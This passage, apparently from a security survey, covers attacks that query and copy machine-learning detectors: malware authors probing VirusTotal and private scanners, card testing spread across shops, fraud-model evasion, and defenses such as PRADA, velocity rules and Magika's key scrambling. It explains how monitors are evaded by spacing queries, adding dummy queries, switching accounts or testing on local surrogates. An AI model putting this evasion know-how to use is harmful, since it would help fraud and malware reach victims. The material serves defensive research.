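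Huang and colleagues also found 99 sequences in which a later version triggered fewer engines than an earlier one. The number of engines fell to zero in 45 sequences, and in 26 of those the drop took 20 to 30 minutes. The submitter needed no more than three extra versions in 69 of the 99 sequences, and no more than ten in 89. Most of these submitters did not evade every engine, but the small number of versions they needed is consistent with the laboratory attacks that succeed within ten queries. A monitor that needs 15 or 50 similar queries before it can act may therefore be too late.

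Some submitters used several accounts or addresses. By comparing files, Huang and colleagues sorted 234 of the 1,623 submitters into 78 groups whose members seemed to be working on the same malware. One group of 13 accounts in Singapore belonged to university researchers who were testing how well antivirus engines cope with evasion and later published their findings. If VirusTotal had banned every submitter that AMDHunter confirmed, it would have banned these researchers too.

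Huang and colleagues checked 406 of the confirmed submitters by hand and found two mistakes. One person was testing a program that collects points in a game, and the other was trying out versions of a chat app. This means 0.49% of the flagged submitters they checked were wrongly flagged, a share they mislabel as a false positive rate.

AMDHunter can't connect the versions if an author submits each one under a new identity, at least not before the second stage. According to both studies, malware authors may also move to private scanners, where neither method could monitor their submissions.

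### Monitoring millions of files a day

If VirusTotal ran a monitor like MalProtect while answering queries, a store of 10,000 files would hold only 9.6 minutes of traffic at 1.5 million files a day. Volumes have since grown. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) reports that at the end of 2021 the service produced nearly 1.7 million reports on an average day and 2.5 million on the busiest. The paper also cites VirusTotal's own count of over two million submissions a day.

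| Files per day | Time that 10,000 stored queries cover | Queries in a seven-day store | False flags per day at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 9.6 minutes | 10.5 million | 1,500 |
| 1.7 million | 8.5 minutes | 11.9 million | 1,700 |
| 2 million | 7.2 minutes | 14 million | 2,000 |

Rashid and Such accept that an attacker could space out queries so that earlier ones leave the store before later ones arrive, but consider this less practical because the attacker would need to know the store's size and would lose time. On VirusTotal, the delay would be small, since waiting ten minutes between queries would stretch a twenty-query attack to just over three hours. The author of the trojan in Anubis's records waited about eight minutes before submitting the third version. At two million files a day, the second version would already have left the store by then. Spacing out queries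 would not affect scores 3A and 4A, however, because they don't depend on the store.

A store that covered the seven days Graziano and colleagues needed would have to be about 1,000 times larger. Memory is not the main obstacle. Even with DREBIN's 58,975 features, a plain row of ones and zeros takes 7.4 kilobytes, so 10.5 million queries would fill 77 gigabytes. (Rashid and Such report 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries, but that is only eight bytes each and looks too low.)

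Searching the store takes much longer. MalProtect needs up to 0.4 seconds per query with 10,000 stored Android apps from AndroZoo, and the time grows in proportion to the size of the store. With 10.5 million, it would need seven minutes. Since 17 files arrive every second, about 7,300 copies of the system would have to run side by side. A graphics processor roughly halved the time in the tests, but that would still leave thousands of copies.

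A cruder comparison is much faster. Van Liebergen and colleagues computed a hash of each file's structure for 235 million files and grouped the files with matching hashes. This took 15 hours, or about 4,400 files per second. In tests on files whose malware family was known, the groups were 90% to 99% pure for the best choices of hash. The method also found 190,000 files that no engine had flagged but that were in groups of mostly malicious files. But it often splits a malware family into several groups, and an attacker who changes a program's structure with each query could probably avoid a match.

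False alarms may be the greater difficulty. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of queries, the rate Chen and colleagues aimed for with images, it would produce 1,500 false flags a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 250 hours, a day's work for about 31 people. For Android alone, 500,000 files a day would produce 500 false flags, while the submitters that AMDHunter confirmed sent an average of 136 files a day. Even if the monitor caught all 136, nearly four out of five flags would be false.

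Requiring a closer match would reduce false flags but also miss more attacks, as Hooda and colleagues found with images. Storing more queries makes the problem worse. To keep the false-flag rate at 0.1% with 10.5 million stored queries, no more than about one in ten billion pairs of honest files could match. That is hardly realistic when so many honest files are new versions of earlier ones or share an installer.

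AMDHunter avoids most of these false alarms by examining a submitter's whole history instead of a single query. It wrongly confirmed only about eight submitters in 102 days, if the hand-checked sample is representative. But it needs several files from the same submitter, and most of the 99 evasive sequences had already lowered their detections within three extra versions.

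## Probing of card payment and fraud systems

Payment systems can link attempts on the same card more easily than malware scanners can link files from the same attack, because every attempt includes the card number. But several companies handle each payment, and most of them see only a fraction of the attempts on any one card.

### What an approval or a decline reveals

When someone pays online, the shop decides which card details to ask for and sends them to a payment gateway, a company that processes payment requests for merchants. The gateway forwards the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines the payment, and the shop receives the decision.

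An approval confirms that the card is active, the details are right and no fraud rule stopped that amount at that shop. A decline is harder to interpret unless its code gives the reason.

Criminals probe this system for two purposes. In card testing, they check whether card details are valid. They may have bought a list of stolen cards without knowing which ones still work, or may be guessing missing details, a practice card networks call enumeration. According to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, testers either make small payments or save cards to customer accounts, so a shop has to protect both functions.

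The other purpose of probing is to learn which kinds of payment a fraud model will accept from cards the criminal already knows to work. What the criminal learns from one card may not hold for the next, because the model's decision also depends on the card's history and the operator can retrain the model at any time. A card's security code, by contrast, is fixed and has a limited number of possible values, so enough guesses are certain to find it.

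### Velocity rules

A velocity rule counts payment attempts that share something, such as a card, device, network address or merchant. It blocks or checks further attempts once the count in a given period gets too high.

Suppose a shop allows ten attempts from one network address in any 60 minutes. A thief who tests 300 stolen cards within five minutes gets answers for only the first ten, because the shop refuses the rest. If the thief instead tests one card every seven minutes, no 60-minute period contains more than nine attempts, so the shop never refuses one and the thief gets through the list in 35 hours.

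A second rule, allowing each address 40 attempts a day, would stretch the slow run to about a week. But a thief with ten addresses would need only 30 attempts from each and could still finish in under four hours. Counting attempts per card would not help either, because the thief uses each card once.

| Count per | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Repeated guesses at one card's details | One attempt on each of many cards |
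| Device or address | Many cards tested from one place | The same test spread over many devices or addresses |
| Merchant | A jump in declines, whatever addresses they come from | A run too small to stand out, or one spread over many merchants |

Stripe warns that a filter based on a single signal, such as the network address, usually can't stop card testing. It suggests combinations. For example, a shop could allow the first attempt from an address and then require a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, for the next several hours. An honest business can also look like a card tester if it retries a large batch of failed subscription payments at once, which produces a similar burst of declines.

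Rate limits blocked only some of the card tests that Stripe stopped during a wave of card testing in 2022. The company reports that it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak. It introduced dozens of new rate limiters, which blocked nearly 40 million card tests that year, about two days' worth at peak volume. Stripe also trained a model to recognise card tests and cut the time needed to launch an updated model from a day or two to less than an hour.

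### Guesses spread over many shops

A shop's velocity rules can't count attempts made at other shops. Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017), in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, measured how much this matters. (They are a different group from the Ali and colleagues who tested AdvQDet.)

A study of 389 popular payment sites found that 47 used 3D Secure, a system in which the issuing bank checks the cardholder's identity before it approves a payment. Of the other 342, 303 allowed at most ten attempts to enter card details, 33 allowed between 11 and 50, and six set no limit.

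A limit of ten attempts gives a guesser only a 1% chance of finding a three-digit security code at any one shop. But each shop counted only its own attempts, so 100 shops with this limit would together allow all 1,000 possible guesses. Halving the limit would only double the number of shops needed.

The shops also asked for different sets of details, which let a guesser check one detail at a time. If one detail has 60 possible values and another has 1,000, guessing both at once can take as many as 60,000 attempts, while guessing them separately takes at most 60 + 1,000 = 1,060.

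Ali and colleagues tested guessing attacks on their own cards. Mastercard's network detected the guessing in fewer than ten attempts, even when they came from several sites. On Visa cards, the researchers made more than 11,000 guesses at security codes without reaching a central limit. Sites with 3D Secure were safe because the issuing bank could see every request for a card, whichever shop it came from. Mastercard's network and these banks had a shared query store, while each shop had only its own records.

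According to Threatpost, Visa objected that the study did not take its fraud prevention systems into account. Mohammed Aamir Ali, one of the researchers, replied that the study did show how an advanced attacker could exploit Visa's layers of protection.

The researchers warned 36 of the sites, and eight made changes within four weeks. Two slowed their responses after repeated failures, and four adopted tighter velocity rules, such as five attempts a day from one network address. The other two began asking for the cardholder's postal address, which may have weakened the whole system by giving guessers two more sites where they could check a postal address.

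None of these changes could stop a guesser from moving to another shop. Ali and colleagues concluded that preventing this would require either all shops to ask for the same details or someone who could see every attempt on a card to count them. Shops had a commercial reason to avoid 3D Secure, since a 2014 industry analysis found that up to 43% of US customers abandoned a payment when its login screen appeared.

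### What card networks and processors do now

Visa now uses Account Attack Intelligence to identify enumeration in the payments that pass through its network. It also sets limits for merchants and expects their banks to enforce them. In its fact sheet, Visa (2025) lists limits of 300,000 enumerated payment attempts a month and an enumeration ratio of 20%. The ratio is a merchant's enumerated attempts divided by all its attempts, and both counts include approved and declined payments.

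Checkout.com, a payment processor, explains in its *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP* that a merchant has to reach both limits to fall under the programme. A grace period for first breaches ended on 1 October 2025. The following merchants are invented:

| Merchant | Attempts per month | Enumerated attempts | Ratio | Over the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% | No, too few |
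| Medium-sized shop | 1,200,000 | 360,000 | 30% | Yes |
| Large marketplace | 10,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 15% | No, ratio too low |

The limits put pressure on sizeable merchants that do little about card testing, but they don't work like a velocity rule. A criminal who spread 300,000 tests in a month over 1,000 merchants would add only 300 to each merchant's count.

Visa has a separate limit for fraud reports and disputes. On 1 April 2026, Visa lowered this limit in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region from 2.2% to 1.5% of a merchant's settled payments, with a minimum of 1,500 cases a month. Successful card tests can count towards the limit if cardholders report them. Declined tests should hardly affect a merchant's rate, because they never become settled payments.

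Visa's figures suggest that its defenses have improved. In its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report*, Visa says it blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks over the previous six months. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*, citing the same report, adds that losses from enumeration fell 16% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The rise in blocked attacks could also mean that criminals tried more often. Neither figure shows how many guesses at one card a criminal could now spread over different shops, so it is unclear whether Visa has closed the gap that the 2017 study found.

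Payment processors can also see attempts made at many shops. In 2025, Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions and said it had raised the company's detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after. The 64% is therefore a relative increase, and the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%.

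The model processes each payment together with the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant, so it can detect a pattern that no single payment reveals, as the stateful monitors for images can. But these are again the company's own figures, published without a false positive rate. They also do not show how many cards a criminal could test before the model detected the activity.

In 2026, Stripe also introduced models customised to a single business, which can use data such as a customer's loyalty status. The company says these models detect at least 15% more fraud for early users without more false positives. That figure covers fraud in general, so it doesn't show whether the models catch more card testing.

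### Learning what a fraud model accepts

A card thief can't practice an attack the way someone attacking an image classifier can, because every query is a real payment that either succeeds or puts the card at risk. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that has to balance trying something new against repeating what has worked.

Their simulated thief makes one payment after another, each with a different card history. The thief chooses some features of each payment, such as the amount, but can't change others and may not know them. A program makes these choices by reinforcement learning, as in REPLICANT, but it starts without any data on genuine payments and learns only from which payments the detector accepts.

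The detector combines a machine learning model with a rule that rejects extreme values. For the model, Lunghi and colleagues tried a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table gives the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. The last column is calculated from the rate for 4,000 attempts.

| Payments | Model | Features the thief can't control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Blocked out of 4,000 |
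|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 1,000 |
| Synthetic | Random forest | Card and terminal history, both unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 2,880 |
| Synthetic | Neural network | Card and terminal history, both unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 120 |
| Real | Random forest | Three-quarters of all features, most of them unknown | 46% | 57% | 64% | 1,440 |
| Real | Neural network | Three-quarters of all features, most of them unknown | 88% | 94% | 96% | 160 |

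In the first row, a thief with only 300 attempts gains nothing from learning, since about 18% of ordinary fraud gets past this detector anyway. A thief with 4,000 attempts learns enough from the early failures that 88% of the last 3,000 payments succeed. A cap on attempts would therefore help a lot in this case.

It would help much less with the neural network, which accepted at least 80% of the first 300 payments in the table. The two models catch 82% and 81% of ordinary fraud on the synthetic payments, but when the histories were unknown, the attack succeeded 28% of the time against one and 97% against the other. Testing the models only on past fraud would not have revealed this difference. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying whether a model becomes more robust if it relies mainly on features that a thief can't control or see.

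The experiment differs from a real payment system in several important ways. Half of the payments in the data were fraudulent, whereas the usual share in banking data is 1% or less. The real payments came from a public dataset that disguises what most features mean, so the researchers chose at random which features the thief could control. The histories of later payments did not include the thief's earlier attempts, so no velocity rule could have caught those attempts. Lunghi and colleagues say their attack is no immediate threat to any real system.

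Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, studied an attacker who learns offline by training a surrogate model on old data from a bank. The attacker checks each planned transfer against this model and sends only those it accepts. This requires about a month of the victim's past transactions, which malware on the victim's device could collect.

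The researchers used real transfers from a large banking group and added artificial fraud. They assumed the bank could inspect the most suspicious 1% of transfers. In one scenario, the attacker planned 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim, and in another, five transfers of €15,000. "Victims protected" in the next table is the share of victims for whom the detector flagged at least one transfer.

| Detector | Transfers missed, 20 planned | Victims protected, 20 planned | Transfers missed, 5 planned | Victims protected, 5 planned |
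|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Active learning | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| BankSealer | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

(XGBoost is another way of combining decision trees. The active learning system also learns from analysts' feedback, and the bank itself used BankSealer.)

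The random forest missed most of the individual transfers in both scenarios, but it flagged at least one for most victims. The surrogate let about 12 of the 20 planned transfers through, and each gave the bank another chance to notice the attack. With five planned transfers, only three or four went ahead, so every detector except logistic regression and BankSealer protected fewer victims. A bank that freezes an account after the first flagged transfer can therefore limit a long attack even with a mediocre detector, but it has little time to stop an attack that uses a few large transfers.

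These results are more realistic than FRAUD-RLA's in that the attacker's own transfers change the victim's history. But an attacker who needs malware on each victim's device can attack far fewer people than one who buys stolen card numbers. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had already shown, on data from a large Italian bank, that imitating a customer's usual behaviour could also hide fraud.

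### Why a blocked payment costs more than a flagged file

A thief whose payment is blocked may lose the use of the card, because the bank can block that too, whereas a malware author whose file is flagged loses at most an account, which is usually easy to replace.

In the first row of the FRAUD-RLA table, the detector blocked 255 of the first 300 payments. If each stolen card cost $10, an invented price, the thief would have lost $2,550 worth of cards before learning very much. But the 45 accepted payments would have brought in $4,500 if each were for $100, whereas a query attack on a malware scanner earns nothing until it succeeds. Blocking cards may therefore not deter the thief unless the shop or bank also limits how much an untested pattern of payments can earn.

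A card tester has much less to lose, because a card that is declined as already cancelled was worthless anyway. The shop pays more, since card networks charge a fee for every attempt. Stripe says that card testing can bankrupt a small merchant within hours. Many declines can also make banks more suspicious of the shop's honest customers, and Stripe warns that this may continue after the testing stops.

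### Fraud reports that arrive late

A bank may not know for weeks whether a payment it approved was fraudulent, because it often finds out only when the cardholder notices the charge and reports it. Until then, the payment looks legitimate, and a model trained on recent data could learn to accept similar ones. If reports took 30 days to arrive, a thief with ten accepted payments a day would have 300 before the first report.

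Many card tests go unreported. Cardholders have little reason to report a declined payment they don't know about, and saving a card to an account usually leaves nothing on their statement. Stripe notes that card networks don't label card tests, so it had to develop its own way to identify past tests before it could train a model on them.

Delays also make it harder for a thief to learn. A shop may cancel an accepted order after a person reviews it, so an approval does not always mean the thief has succeeded. FRAUD-RLA's simulated thief gets the correct answer immediately, and Lunghi and colleagues list delayed feedback among the additions for future versions.

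Criminals can also deliberately wait between testing a card and using it. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) analysed card data recovered from two criminal sources, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, and linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa says criminals collect card details slowly to avoid detection, then spend quickly before fraud controls can react. A velocity rule that looks back an hour or a day can't connect a test to a much later purchase. But the records existed, since Visa made the connection afterwards, and banks might have used them to replace the cards in the meantime.

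## Local surrogates and private scanners

Rate limits, bans and similarity monitors only act on queries that reach the service. If an attacker tests a sample somewhere else, the service has nothing to count or compare. Malware authors have four main ways to do this:

| Where the attacker tests samples | Queries the real service receives |
|---|---|
| A surrogate model trained on public data | One or a few per finished sample |
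| A surrogate trained on the target's answers | Many while the attacker builds it, then one or a few per finished sample |
| A copy of the product on the attacker's own computer | None |
| A private scanning service that shares nothing with antivirus companies | None |

### Why an attack on one detector can fool another

A transfer attack works when two detectors make similar mistakes. Detectors trained on similar files tend to rely on similar features, so a change that makes a program look harmless to one often has some effect on the other.

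A change that gets a file past the surrogate may still lower the target's score too little. Suppose a surrogate and its target both give a file a score of 0.95 and flag anything that scores 0.90 or more. A change that lowers the surrogate's score to 0.88 might lower the target's score only to 0.91. The attacker can allow for this by making further changes until the surrogate's score is, say, 0.60, but this helps only if those changes also lower the target's score.

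*PRADA* (2018) measured how much the surrogate's design matters. The researchers attacked each of five neural networks, which had one to five layers and read handwritten digits, through surrogates of all five designs. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, fewer attacks transferred than when the designs matched.

By contrast, agreement (the share of inputs for which both models give the same answer) was usually at least as high with a surrogate more complex than the target as with one of the same design. An attacker can therefore have a surrogate that predicts the target's answers well but doesn't help much in evading it.

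### A public model inside Gmail

An attacker doesn't have to train a surrogate if the provider has published the model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, Google's open-source model for identifying file types. Running every malware scanner on every email attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks attachments for known signatures. It then uses Magika and other file-type checks to send each one to a suitable scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another kind of file, the PDF may go to a scanner not designed to detect it.

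At the time, Gmail used the same version of Magika that Google had published. The researchers confirmed this by sending a few samples through Gmail and then did the rest of the search on their own computers.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size. In a first test on 1,130 files, changing five bytes per file was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them, but some of the altered files might no longer have opened. When the researchers required files in seven common formats to remain valid, they had to change 13 bytes to reach 90%.

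These figures measure how often Magika was wrong, not how often Gmail delivered malware. With Gmail's permission, the researchers tested the whole system by sending a modified malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and it also had to pass Gmail's other file-type checks. The test shows that such an attack was possible but does not measure how often it would succeed.

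A query monitor would have had little chance of detecting this attack, because the thousands of trials took place elsewhere and Gmail received only a few test messages and the finished file.

### Programs judged by what they do

Some detectors run a program in a sandbox and classify it by the sequence of system functions it calls. This makes a transfer attack harder, because malware may behave differently each time it runs, so a sequence that evaded the surrogate once may not occur again.

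Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) recorded several runs of a program before deciding which extra function calls to add. They counted an attack as successful only if the modified program still evaded the detector when it ran again. Their attack, *Tarallo*, succeeded up to 99% of the time against two research detectors and added 27 calls on average. The program kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases.

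The 99% figure is the best result from experiments that included attackers with full access to the detector, so it doesn't show a typical transfer rate. In the more realistic setting, the attacker worked on a surrogate and assumed only that the target, like the surrogate, classified sequences of function calls. Digregorio and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and did not test a commercial product.

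### Finishing local work with a few queries

An imperfect surrogate can still save an attacker most of the queries. If each finished sample has a 35% chance of evading the target, the attacker can prepare several and submit them one at a time until one passes. The next table gives the chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent.

| Chance for each sample | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
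|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 35% | 35% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

The real chances are probably lower. If the surrogate does not use a feature that the target relies on, all the samples may fail for the same reason.

The target's answers can also help the attacker improve the surrogate. Nasr and colleagues tested a version of Magika that read slightly different parts of each file, at secret positions. An attacker could narrow down the likely positions by submitting specially made files and observing how the model classified them. The attacker then needed fewer surrogates to find changes that transferred to the target.

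REPLICANT, the Android attack that practises on a surrogate, needed an average of 7.4 queries to the target. An attacker could send so few queries from different accounts, days apart. The attacker can also make the samples as different from one another as possible, since no sample has to build on the answer to the previous one. A monitor that recognises features shared by all the variants, as MalProtect tries to do, might still connect them. If the first sample passes, the service has recorded only one query, which it judged harmless.

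### Copying a detector through its answers

An attacker can train a surrogate on public data or, as *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) notes, on the target's own answers. The second method takes many queries to the service, which a monitor can examine.

The monitor in *PRADA* looks at the distances between queries from one account. It works as follows:

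1. It compares each new query with earlier ones that received the same answer and records the distance to the closest. To save time, it leaves out earlier queries that were themselves very close to another.
2. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values, those more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how closely the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
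4. If the number is below a set threshold, it raises an alarm.

The distances between an ordinary user's queries should vary, forming something close to a bell curve. Someone copying a model often starts with a few real images and makes thousands of artificial ones by altering them in steps of a fixed size. Many of the distances are therefore almost equal, which produces a sharp spike.

In tests on handwritten digits, two attacks of this kind began with 100 real images and then switched to artificial ones. PRADA detected them soon after the switch, at 120 and 130 queries, and raised no false alarms. An attack that started with thousands of random images took 5,560 queries to detect, but it was also slow to produce a useful copy of the model.

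An attacker who was detected early could still have a rough copy of the target. With the best training method, a surrogate trained on only the 100 real images matched the target's answers 83% of the time, and this rose to 98% after 102,400 queries. But the share of transfer attacks that produced a particular wrong answer rose from 6.5% to 39%, so PRADA did more to prevent effective attacks than to prevent rough copying.

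Returning labels instead of scores had a similar effect. In a test with 500 real images, returning scores increased agreement by at most three percentage points but raised the share of transfer attacks that produced any wrong answer from 48% to 65%.

### How attackers can get around PRADA

Attackers can avoid detection by altering images in larger steps. On traffic signs, such an attack went undetected at the looser thresholds. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries but caused many false alarms when a simulated car submitted a series of pictures of one sign while approaching it.

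An attacker can also add dummy queries that make the distances look normal. The researchers estimated that this would take three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones. One attack with 1,600 useful queries would need at least 4,764 dummy queries. The real number could be higher, because the researchers calculated it from the distances the dummy queries would need, without producing the images, and simple methods such as adding random noise did not fool the monitor.

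Switching accounts may be cheaper. PRADA keeps separate records for each account and does not test an account until it has recorded more than 100 distances. An attacker could therefore send all 102,400 queries from 1,024 accounts, 100 from each, without being tested. At 26 cents per phone verification, those accounts would cost about $266.

Newer copying methods avoid the steps that would reveal the copying. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA does not work well against KnockoffNets, which sends ordinary images from an unrelated collection instead of making artificial ones. Someone copying a malware scanner could do the same with real programs, since large malware collections are available to researchers. PRADA also wrongly flagged many benign programs in Rashid and Such's tests.

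Some defenses slightly alter the scores they return so that a copy trained on them is less accurate. According to *D-ADD*, this gives almost no protection if the defense leaves the most likely label unchanged, to avoid misleading honest users, and the attacker uses only that label. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes another countermeasure, in which the attacker submits several altered versions of each input and averages the scores, which cancels much of the added noise.

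### An antivirus product on the attacker's own computer

Anyone can install an antivirus product and scan files with it. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (2022), Rigaki and Garcia studied how to copy such products with active learning, in which the attacker trains an early copy and uses it to choose which files to query next, often those it classifies with the least confidence. They describe antivirus products as very complex to copy, partly because malware keeps changing.

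Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tried this on a larger scale with 11 antivirus products, ten of them commercial. They scanned files on their own computer, and no product limited the number of queries. Two of Rigaki and Garcia's model designs, trained on the products' verdicts, agreed with the products 94.7% and 94.5% of the time. A new model that also learned which parts of a file affected each product's verdict agreed 97.4% of the time.

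These percentages are less impressive than they look. The products were right about 91.5% of the test files, so a perfect malware detector that had never queried them would have agreed with them 91.5% of the time. The copies learned something about each product's own errors, but most of the agreement comes from the copy and the product both recognising malware.

The scanner's location matters because of the number of queries involved. Yang and colleagues used an average of 66.5 queries per malware sample to find the parts of the files that mattered. For about 120,600 samples, that is eight million queries per product. These would take about 64 hours on one computer at the average speed they report, but 88 years under the daily cap on a free VirusTotal account.

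Some transfer attacks worked poorly despite the high agreement. The researchers ran two general-purpose attacks against the new surrogates and tested the resulting files on the real products. On average, GAMMA, which adds content from benign programs, evaded the products 9% of the time, and MalGuise, which reroutes function calls, evaded them 21% of the time. An attack that used the model's predictions about which parts of a file mattered succeeded 84% of the time.

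The researchers attribute the difference to how the products detect most malware. For 93% of the samples, detection depended on fewer than 20 specific points in the file. Adding harmless content can change a surrogate's overall assessment of the file while leaving those points intact, so the real product still detects the malware.

After the more successful attack, 44 of the 48 programs checked still worked. The study covered only static scans, which examine a file without running it. Yang and colleagues accept that a product might still catch the altered malware when it runs, or through analysis in the cloud.

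### Scanners that keep their customers' files secret

Installing dozens of antivirus products takes time and money. VirusTotal avoids this, but it shares samples with antivirus companies, which may then learn to detect them. A private scanning service, also called a no-distribute scanner, runs a file through many engines and promises not to share it.

Recorded Future's *Uncover Unseen Malware Samples With No Distribute Scanners* gives some idea of how much criminals relied on such services. The security company collected links to scan results that people had posted on criminal forums and marketplaces between January and May 2018. It then checked whether the same files had ever appeared on a shared scanner:

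| Where the sample appeared | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Private scanners only | 75% |
| Private scanner first, shared scanner later | 11% |
| Shared scanner first, private scanner later | 14% |

(The last two figures are calculated from the company's breakdown of the remaining 25%.)

Recorded Future matched files by their hashes, so the 75% may be too high. Some malware comes from builders, programs that produce a file with a new hash for each buyer, and a shared scanner may have received a different file from the same builder. The figures also leave out authors who tested their malware without posting the results. The figures are more than eight years old and may not reflect how criminals use such services now.

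Criminals post scan results partly as advertising, since a scan with no detections helps them sell malware. One seller's advertisement for a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency included links to results from two private scanners. Both scanned the program's files again on 1 March 2018, and a related sample first reached a shared scanner 41 days later, on 11 April.

When sellers publicly post scan results as advertising, a company can monitor its network for the file hashes in those results and raise an alert if one appears. This only works if the victim receives exactly the file that the seller scanned.

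The operator of a private scanner has little reason to limit or report customers who probe antivirus engines, because they pay for this probing. Stopping it requires action against the service itself. US prosecutors pursued the people behind one such service, Scan4You, and authorities seized another, AVCheck, in 2025. Recorded Future noted in 2018 that many private scanners did not last long because police and security researchers targeted them. After a service closes, its customers still have the samples they finished, and they can move to another scanner or install the antivirus products themselves.

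### Making the published model a worse guide

A provider can't stop local testing, but it can try to make the results less useful against the real detector. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making Gmail's private version of Magika different from the public one:

| Change to the private model | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain it from a different random start | With ten bytes changed, 35% of attacks from one surrogate succeeded, compared with 90% on the published model | Training more surrogates restored much of the success |
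| Read different parts of each file | Far fewer attacks transferred from a single surrogate | With thousands of surrogates, success rose above 90% |
| Train it on files altered to fool it | Small changes became less effective | Larger changes still worked, and accuracy on ordinary files fell |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | With 50 bytes changed, 20% of attacks succeeded | It does not stop an attacker who has the key or can make many queries |

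The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training, which means training it on altered files. This lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training allowed for changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% for 15 bytes. On a service that handles billions of emails, even a drop of two percentage points would send a large number of harmless files to the wrong scanner. Adversarial training worked better for AdvDA, the Windows detector that Li and colleagues retrained on evasive malware.

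The secret key worked best. Before the model processes a file, the system scrambles each block of 16 bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Two models with different keys therefore receive the same change to a file in different forms, so a change that fools one model is unlikely to fool the other. Full AES encryption uses at least ten rounds, but here each additional round made the model less accurate.

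To test this defense, the researchers trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 bytes changed, only 20% of the attacks transferred, and some of those may have succeeded because altering that many bytes can confuse the model by chance. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Google has deployed the defense in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say their original attacks no longer work there.

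The secret key does not make Magika robust to every attack. An attacker who queried the protected model directly did better than one who relied on transfer. Rate limits and monitoring can make direct attacks harder, so they complement the key, which makes attacks developed locally less useful.

### Keeping part of the detector on the server

The key can stay secret only if it stays on Google's servers. If an antivirus company put a key in the software on its customers' computers, an attacker could probably extract it, or test files on the installed copy without knowing the key.

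An antivirus company could instead let the installed product handle clear cases and send doubtful files to a model on its server. An attacker who disconnected the computer would see only the installed product's verdicts. To get the server model's verdicts, the attacker would have to send it queries, which the company could count and compare. However, customers without a connection would get weaker protection, and some customers would object to sending confidential files. The study that attacked the 11 antivirus products doesn't show how much this would help, because it didn't measure what cloud analysis would have caught.

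*Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes decoys for products that have to work locally. The scanner keeps its original signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware, and adds decoy signatures that respond irregularly to similar content. Someone probing the scanner then gets many misleading changes of verdict, which make the original signatures harder to find. In tests on the open-source scanner ClamAV, the best probing method needed up to 283 times as many queries on average when decoys were added.

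This slowdown hinders large-scale copying more than an attack on one file. If probing a file took 1.9 seconds before, as in the same team's earlier study, it would now take about nine minutes. A malware author can easily wait that long, but probing 120,600 files on one computer would take two years instead of 64 hours.

The decoys also wrongly flagged an additional 0.09% of benign files. A company with a million benign files would get about 890 extra false alarms.

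### Changing the detector over time

Frequent updates to a detector could make a surrogate out of date, but the usual pace of updates seems too slow to do this. Yang and colleagues retested their surrogates on later versions of seven products, and average agreement fell from 97.5% to 95.9% over seven months. The samples they had altered at the start also remained mostly effective; their average evasion rate fell by seven percentage points.

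They suggest updating signatures faster and having the scanner choose at random between several sets of patterns. An attacker then couldn't be sure that a file that passed one scan would pass the next. They did not test either idea. Random choice could also make a scanner sometimes miss malware it would otherwise have caught, unless every set is equally good. An attacker with an installed copy also receives each update, so faster updates would make the attacker retest more often but would not prevent retesting.
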